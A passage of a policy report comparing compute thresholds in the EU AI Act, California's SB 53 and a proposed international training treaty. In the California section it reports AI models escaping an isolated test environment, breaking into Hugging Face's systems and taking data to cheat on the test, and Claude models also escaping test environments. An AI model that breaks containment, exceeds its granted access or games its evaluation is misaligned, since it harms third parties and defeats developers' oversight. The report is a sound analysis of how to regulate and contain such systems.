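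Whether that trade favors the United States depends on when the most important advances come. Transformer argues that a lead of a few years could become permanent if AI systems soon take over AI research. If progress is slower, Chinese factories have time to catch up. The US government would also lose information if Huawei succeeded. BIS can make Nvidia's customers explain who uses their chips, but it cannot require this of a Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips at home.

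## The EU's rule for counting compute in modified models

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model offered on the European market, wherever it was trained, whereas the US rule on rented chips applies to data centers. The Act's duties apply to the model's "provider", usually the developer that offers the model under its own name. The European Commission mainly counts computing operations to decide which models call for extra duties and who the provider is after someone else modifies a model.

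### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two grounds for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The second is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include compute, the number of parameters, the training data, and the kinds of input and output.

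Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must estimate the model's total compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can then contest the presumption by arguing, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

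The EU's threshold is low enough to allow for some of the recent fall in training compute. Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, 7.3 × 10^25 operations, is below the 10^26 threshold that American lawmakers have used but well above the EU's.

### Which operations count

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines apply the rule like this:

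| Work | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded data |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No |
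| Failed experiments and safety tests | No |

If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer must count the operations used to generate all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, and an estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

The distillation example from earlier shows how these rules work along a chain of models. Company A trains a teacher, company B trains a student on the teacher's private answers, and company C modifies the student:

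| Company | Operations counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed |
| B | 2.7 × 10^24 for pretraining, 5 × 10^22 for the answers and 9 × 10^21 for training on them | About 2.8 × 10^24, below the threshold |
| C | 5 × 10^23 for the modification | About 18 percent of B's total, so C is not a provider |

B has to count the operations A's chips performed to generate the answers. If B bought the answers from a commercial service, it probably doesn't know that number, because A keeps the size of its model secret.

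The much larger omission is A's 10^26 operations. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series prepared for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain that such compute is hard to attribute because nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute spent on one model improves the data it produces for another. Adding all of A's compute to the total for B's small student would also greatly overstate what the student can do. Leaving it out is therefore defensible, but a student's total can then badly understate its capability.

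### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Act, a developer that improves its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it uses. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text made this explicit.

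An outsider becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Take a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations:

- Line for becoming a provider: 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations
- Modification: 10^24 operations
- Share of the original: 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^25) = 3.3 percent

The modification would use about 320 H100s for ninety days, but its compute would be only a tenth of the threshold. Under this test, it would not create a new provider, no matter how much capability it adds.

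Under the Commission's general principle, a modifier becomes a provider when it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission calls the one-third threshold "indicative" and says it will assess cases individually. But it offers no other measure of a significant change, so a modifier that did this calculation could reasonably conclude that it did not have a provider's duties.

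If a modification crosses the compute threshold and the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document its changes and meet the copyright and data-summary duties for the data it added.

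Many modifiers won't know the original's total, because developers rarely publish it. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. In the example, this has the odd result that a modification of 5 × 10^24 operations would make a company a provider only if it didn't know the original's compute.

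The two thresholds also let a modified model exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose an original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. But the outsider used only 31 percent of the original's compute, less than the third that would make it a provider, and the original developer's own model remains below the systemic-risk threshold. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The guidelines also have no rule for several outsiders who modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original's compute.

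### How much a cheap modification can add

The 5- to 20-fold estimate for post-training in the first section comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training compute the original model would have needed to match the improved version through ordinary training. For example, researchers trained a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20 on those tests.

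| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts and math | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
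| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| More training on cleaned technical text | about 5 on science and technology, over 67 on math | 10% | unchanged |

Even the most compute-intensive change here uses less than a third of the compute the EU's threshold allows. In the example, a fivefold gain would make the model perform on the affected tasks as if its developer had trained it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

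These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them on other researchers' papers, ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also didn't know how the gains would change with larger models. Most of the gains apply to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to improve performance broadly.

Reasoning models provided newer evidence in 2025. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built by training GPT-4o further with less than 10 percent of its original training compute. Accuracy rose from 48 to 77 percent on a graduate-level science test and from 50 to 95 percent on hard math problems, though o1 also worked longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning after pretraining, improved from 10 to 71 percent on the AIME math contest. That reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the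 base model's pretraining. An outside developer making either change would have stayed below the one-third threshold. Kaplan's 2026 comparison confirms that o1 improved greatly but gives no compute figure, so the 10 percent remains Epoch AI's estimate.

DeepSeek modified another company's model in its distillation experiment, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers. One pass of this training took roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, about a fortieth of 3.3 × 10^22, the least compute with which modifying a model could make anyone a provider.

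Some modifications that use little compute also add little capability. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI trained a 405-billion-parameter model to favor answers that another AI model had rated as more useful, using about 5 × 10^20 operations on top of the original 4 × 10^25. They report that average test scores rose only three points, from 58.2 to 61.2. A regulator therefore can't assume that every small modification matters, but it also can't tell from the amount of compute which ones do.

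### Epoch AI's three problems

In the same 2025 article, written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI identified three problems with rules based on training compute. The EU's rule addresses some of them better than others.

The EU gives operations in reasoning training and pretraining the same weight, although reasoning training added far more to o1's capability than the same amount of extra pretraining would have. This does limited harm to the 10^25 threshold, because pretraining alone takes many frontier models past it. It does more harm to the one-third threshold, which compares the post-training compute of a modification with the mostly pretraining compute of the original model.

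Developers also use compute outside the usual stages of training, for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. The EU's rule covers more of this compute than President Biden's executive order, which left out synthetic data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget. But the EU would stop counting that compute if Microsoft made the data public, and its rule leaves out the training of reward models and of the teacher models used in distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute, so a rule that leaves out the teacher's training excludes most of the compute behind such a model.

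A model's usefulness also depends on its tools and on how long it works. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a much better programmer by giving it tools and access to files, and OpenAI's o3 does better on tests when it can use tools. These changes add no training operations, so neither EU threshold accounts for them. The European Commission can still designate a model on other grounds, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of its reach or the software built around it. That power partly solves the problem, provided that somebody notices the model and alerts the Commission.

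Epoch AI still considers compute counts useful for choosing which models deserve scrutiny. The EU's threshold serves this purpose, because crossing it leads to evaluations. The one-third line doesn't select modified models for scrutiny in the same way, because a modifier who stays below it has no provider's duty to test anything.

### The Commission's reasons and its critics

The Commission did not want every small change to turn a user into a provider. It expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model substantially and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will alter the risks. It made the threshold relative to the original model's compute to treat large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same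 amount of data takes more operations. It accepts that few modifications cross the threshold today and expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

These are good reasons for giving duties to those who make very large modifications. They don't show that smaller ones are safe to ignore, and the guidelines cite no experiments to support a threshold of one third. Because the threshold is relative, it also allows larger unreported changes to larger models. Someone who adds 4 × 10^22 operations to a model that took 1.1 × 10^23 becomes a provider, but could add 25 times as many to the model in the example without becoming one.

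In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behavior directly. A tester would score the original and modified models on several broad abilities and add up the absolute differences, d = Σ|C_o,i − C_a,i|, where C_o,i and C_a,i are the two models' scores on ability i. If d exceeded a limit set by policymakers, the modified model would count as new. They would accept compute as a substitute only if experiments showed that it predicts d. They doubt that one compute threshold could work for every method, because some methods achieve the same change with less compute and because removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200 is an extreme example.

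Testing behavior costs more than counting operations. This version also relies on broad ability scores, which Pacchiardi and colleagues say are unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. A modification that only made a model better at designing pathogens could go undetected, so a regulator would have to add tests for the dangerous skills it cares about.

Other critics worry that the rules cover too much. MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* warned of "scope creep", because the Act's preamble could impose duties on anyone who alters a general-purpose model. Developers such as France's Mistral sell tools for making such changes. The one-third threshold largely removes this worry. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect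 measure for now but asks for a capability-based alternative.

Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the main threshold to 10^26 operations. They thought 10^25 would include too many older models and preferred to concentrate the Commission's limited staff on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Anthropic's later disclosure is strong evidence against this change, because a 10^26 threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The researchers had recognized that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, even though a shortage of staff is a reason to raise it. They recommended reviewing the figure twice a year.

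### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit checks. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the threshold is still 10^25 operations. The Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The one-third threshold appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission can change it without amending the law.

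The larger change was in enforcement. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The panel of 60 scientists whose alerts can lead to a designation has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

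Direct evaluation could reveal a capable model that the compute count missed. It is harder to use when an outsider's modification falls below the one-third threshold, because the outsider is then not a provider whom the Commission could fine. The original developer must keep assessing the risks of its own model, but if it has published the weights, it may never learn about the modification.

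## California's compute threshold and the Hugging Face incident

California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and no state agency can extend coverage to a model below it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and the state's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report it. The two competing explanations are that the law depends too heavily on training compute and that it defines a reportable incident too narrowly.

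### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

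| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its own safety framework |
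| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Let employees report dangers anonymously within the company | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for such risks and how it uses outside evaluators, but it largely decides how much testing is enough. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

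The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The definition does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. It also seems to exclude companies that modify someone else's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold.

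### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The company had been testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and obtained information that would let them cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

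According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails because it believed the environment was isolated, and no person told the models to leave it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and temporarily paused some of its work on frontier models. By August 18 it had strengthened its containment and monitoring and slowed some training.

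### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The models broke into another company, and nobody was hurt.
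- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. There is no sign that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but without any injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to provoke this behavior.

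The incident comes closest to the fourth kind. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would escape, so the exclusion might not apply. But the models must also have deceived OpenAI. Getting past a technical barrier is not clearly deception, and any deception of Hugging Face would not count. A lawyer could argue either side, but the state's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the text.

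On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under a different law, California's Unfair Competition Law, which is a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about it. The suit seeks civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

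A general law like this needs neither a compute threshold nor a list of AI incidents. But the state can use it only after learning of an incident, and OpenAI and Hugging Face had both made this one public. Bonta also complained that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

### Which explanation the documents support

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says California's own review blames the law's reliance on its compute threshold, while the press has mostly blamed the definition of an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the law "sets a high bar" for what companies must report, and that advocates of stronger regulation want it lowered to cover incidents like the recent hackings.

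Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the review in September, asking state agencies whether companies should have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16. It recommends requiring companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and giving them two days for most reports instead of 15, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

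This clearly supports the press's explanation. The evidence for McCandlish's explanation is weaker. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists about a dozen of the report's recommendations, and none would change the 10^26 threshold. This doesn't prove him wrong, because a news summary could easily omit a criticism of the law's definitions. The state is also reviewing the threshold separately, with a first report due by January 1, 2027, which may be why the November recommendations focus on other things.

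Other critics of the law also focused on incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would not change the definition of a frontier model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, but that bill used the same figure of 10^26 operations.

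Even without the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, because the incident wasn't one of the four kinds that California's law covers. With a wider definition and the same threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the incident if at least one of the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a total for either GPT-5.6 Sol or the prototype, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold would also have excluded the incident.

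The threshold could easily matter in the next case. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Engadget, Anthropic said in July that Claude models had also escaped from test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If any of those incidents involved only such models, Anthropic would not have to report it even under the wider definition. McCandlish has therefore identified a real defect, regardless of the state report, and California would have to fix both the threshold and the definition to ensure that developers must report a similar incident.

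### Whether compute works as a first filter

Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds partly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on the grounds that they only select models for closer testing. That defense only partly fits SB 53, which requires a large developer that crosses the threshold to assess its own model and publish a summary, but does not require independent testing.

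Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, and Yo Shavit argued over thresholds again in June 2026. Shavit stressed that a threshold spares small developers. The California Legislature shared that aim, writing in SB 53 that it wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

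SB 53's revenue test already distinguishes small developers from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sparing small developers is a good reason to have a size test, but it doesn't justify adding a compute threshold. Among the larger companies, the threshold exempts models that took less compute, which by 2026 included some of the most capable in the world. It can also exempt a whole company if none of its models has crossed the threshold.

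The compute test also covers developers that have little revenue but have raised enough money for a very large training run, though only with the lighter duties. And it keeps the law from applying to every large bank or retailer that trains a modest model of its own. A test based on how much a company spends on AI could do both without anyone counting operations.

The California Department of Technology will have to weigh these options when it reviews the definitions. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan their training runs in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the fourfold error in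 Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4 shows. Revenue is easier to verify because companies keep audited accounts. Capability fails the first criterion because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it.

### What the alternatives would have caught

The table compares the main proposals in three situations: the Hugging Face incident, a leading company's model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a dangerous model from a small developer.

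| Rule | Hugging Face incident | Leading model below 10^26 | Small developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No | No | No |
| Threshold of 10^25, with a revenue or spending test | Not without a wider definition of incidents | Yes, if above 10^25 | No |
| Duties for whole companies, based on revenue or AI spending | Not without a wider definition of incidents | Yes | No |
| Capability tests | Perhaps, if earlier results had led to stricter containment | Yes | Only if somebody tests it |
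| Outside auditors | Perhaps, by finding weaknesses in the test environment | Yes, if they examine the whole company | No |
| The state report's recommendations | Yes, if the models count as frontier models | Depends on how the new law defines a frontier model | No |

Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with revenue or spending tests, would cover models like Opus 4 if Nesov's revised estimate is right. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest ones. He said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

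Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, because the proposed threshold is more than a tenth of the compute used to train a model that took fewer than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^25 operations would also cost about $35 million at the rental prices used earlier for Covenant-72B, which most small firms can't afford today. Sacks's objection will become stronger as chips get cheaper, but a revenue or spending test would largely address it by exempting small companies regardless of how much compute they use.

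Rules that apply to companies instead of models would cover everything a large developer trains, tests or uses internally. They suit the Hugging Face incident well because the test environment belonged to the company and several models shared it. A safety rule about such environments makes little sense if it depends on how many operations were used to train each model. Company rules also don't become weaker when training gets cheaper. Their main gap is that they can miss a developer with little revenue, because SB 53's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year and a new company can train a strong model before it has sold anything. A spending test would narrow this gap, but neither test would cover a small group that modifies a downloaded model.

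Capability tests measure what the law is meant to regulate, so developers can't avoid them by training more efficiently. Their weakness is that the results can come too late. OpenAI's models escaped during such a test, after the company had reduced their guardrails to find out what they could do. A rule triggered by a high score would not have applied in time unless tests of a predecessor or an early version had already led to stricter containment. Capability tests therefore work better alongside a rule about how to conduct them safely.

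Outside auditors could check the containment itself. In 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside audits. California has created a framework for licensing independent verifiers (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405). California has until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verifiers and until December 1 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

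Bonta's lawsuit calls OpenAI's test environment "flawed and exploitable". If that is right, a competent auditor had a fair chance of noticing, though the models used a previously unknown flaw that an auditor might also have missed. An auditor could more easily have noticed that OpenAI wasn't watching the models closely enough to stop them. Auditors also have to be willing to criticize their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state report suggests that officials could choose which auditor evaluates which company.

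### The state report's other recommendations

According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies, and independent testers would check models during training and before release. Companies would need a tested plan for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The power to order a shutdown would have done little in July unless someone had noticed the escape and told the state while it was happening.

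The report also recommends that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they use for AI systems that do AI research. The state could then cap that share. This would limit an activity directly, so nobody would have to infer a model's capability from the size of its training run, which is the weakest step in compute monitoring.

However, a cap on the share of a company's chips used for automated research doesn't limit the number it can use. Under a 10 percent cap, a company with 500,000 chips could use 50,000 for automated research, and if it doubled its chips it could use 100,000. Wiblin, who strongly supports the cap, warns that the law would also have to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the limit by calling the work something else. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed most of the report but did not mention the cap.

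### The federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the version introduced in July would apply the same basic approach nationally, including safety frameworks, incident reports and definitions of catastrophic risk. If it also copied SB 53's definition of an incident, it would not have covered the Hugging Face case, for the same reason. Its full licensing system would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, so that part is a company-based rule.

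The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. On its own, that requirement would not have covered the prototype, which OpenAI was testing internally and did not plan to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, fits the incident best. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face. This liability would apply whether or not anyone was hurt, and it would give developers a reason to contain their models before any regulator had measured their training compute or tested them. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

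California may act sooner, though not necessarily by much. Wiblin explains that its legislature returns on December 7 and that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies might challenge a law in court, for example by arguing that California was regulating conduct outside its borders.

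A delay until 2028 matters most for any new compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the rate used earlier in this report, lowering the threshold to 10^25 gains only about 15 months, and the delay would use up 13 of them.

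## Proposed international limits on training compute

California and the EU let developers train models of any size if they meet certain requirements, but some researchers want governments to ban large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they would keep the limits until somebody does, possibly for decades.

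### What the draft treaty would ban

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New training run below 10^22 | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a registered, monitored building |

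The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold and a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. People could keep running those models, since many are public and can't be recalled, but they could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because training methods would improve before any treaty took effect. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

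A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

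### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 chips, move them into declared buildings and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The rules would also cover clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, partly to prevent secret training across many small sites. Any cluster that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in chip memory exceeds that limit, so its owner would have to register it.

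The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns them, and a banned run on them would take a very long time. But small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily locate data centers with 100,000 chips and can probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports, police work and whistleblowers to find the smaller ones.

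Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from running existing models, which the treaty would allow. They could work inside the data centers, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspections this intrusive have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

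Chips that report their own activity would reduce the number of inspectors a treaty requires, but Ansari finds that the most needed hardware is also the least developed. By one estimate he cites, chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to build a reliable operation counter into their products, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors in data centers for most of its first decade, unless engineers found a way to add monitoring devices to existing chips.

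The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that refused to comply. As a last resort, the treaty would authorize sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, and members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. These terms ask a lot of two rival nuclear powers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

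### How long a sixteen-chip limit lasts

The treaty leaves small clusters alone on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model on them. That becomes less true each year that training gets cheaper. Take a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, and an owner who runs sixteen H100s for a full year:

- Operations in a year: 16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23
- Shortfall: 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^23) = 500-fold
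- Years to close it: log 500 ÷ log r, where r is the yearly fall in the compute needed

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 15 |
| 1.2-fold | 34 |

The first two rows use the rates researchers have measured for capability scores and text prediction. The other two show what successfully slowing research might achieve.

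Scher and colleagues assume faster chips, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Sixteen of these chips would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year and reach the amount the treaty bans in two years instead of five. The shortfall would then be 200-fold and would close in 3.0 or 4.8 years at the two measured rates.

Several other assumptions matter more. The calculation starts from a capability that takes 10^26 operations. If a dangerous capability takes only 10^25, sixteen chips would be enough after 2.2 to 3.6 years. The calculation also assumes that savings found on huge clusters work equally well on sixteen chips, which is doubtful because some of the most important savings help mainly at large scale. It assumes that the owner knows the best methods, although leading companies keep theirs secret. Finally, it assumes that the model fits in the chips' combined memory of 1,280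 gigabytes. At roughly 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. These last three assumptions all make the limit look shorter-lived than it probably is.

The calculation assumes the owner trains a model from scratch, but a small developer could start from published weights and train on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with less than a tenth of the compute that would need approval under the treaty. A model trained this way would not exceed the best existing model, so the treaty could still prevent advances beyond that model, but it would do less to stop existing capabilities from reaching more people.

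Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to fall to eight chips. Lowering it that far would gain about five months if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or eight months if it falls threefold. Slowing the decline in compute needed would gain far more time, as the lower half of the table shows, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

### Restricting research

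The treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. Countries would check each other's compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

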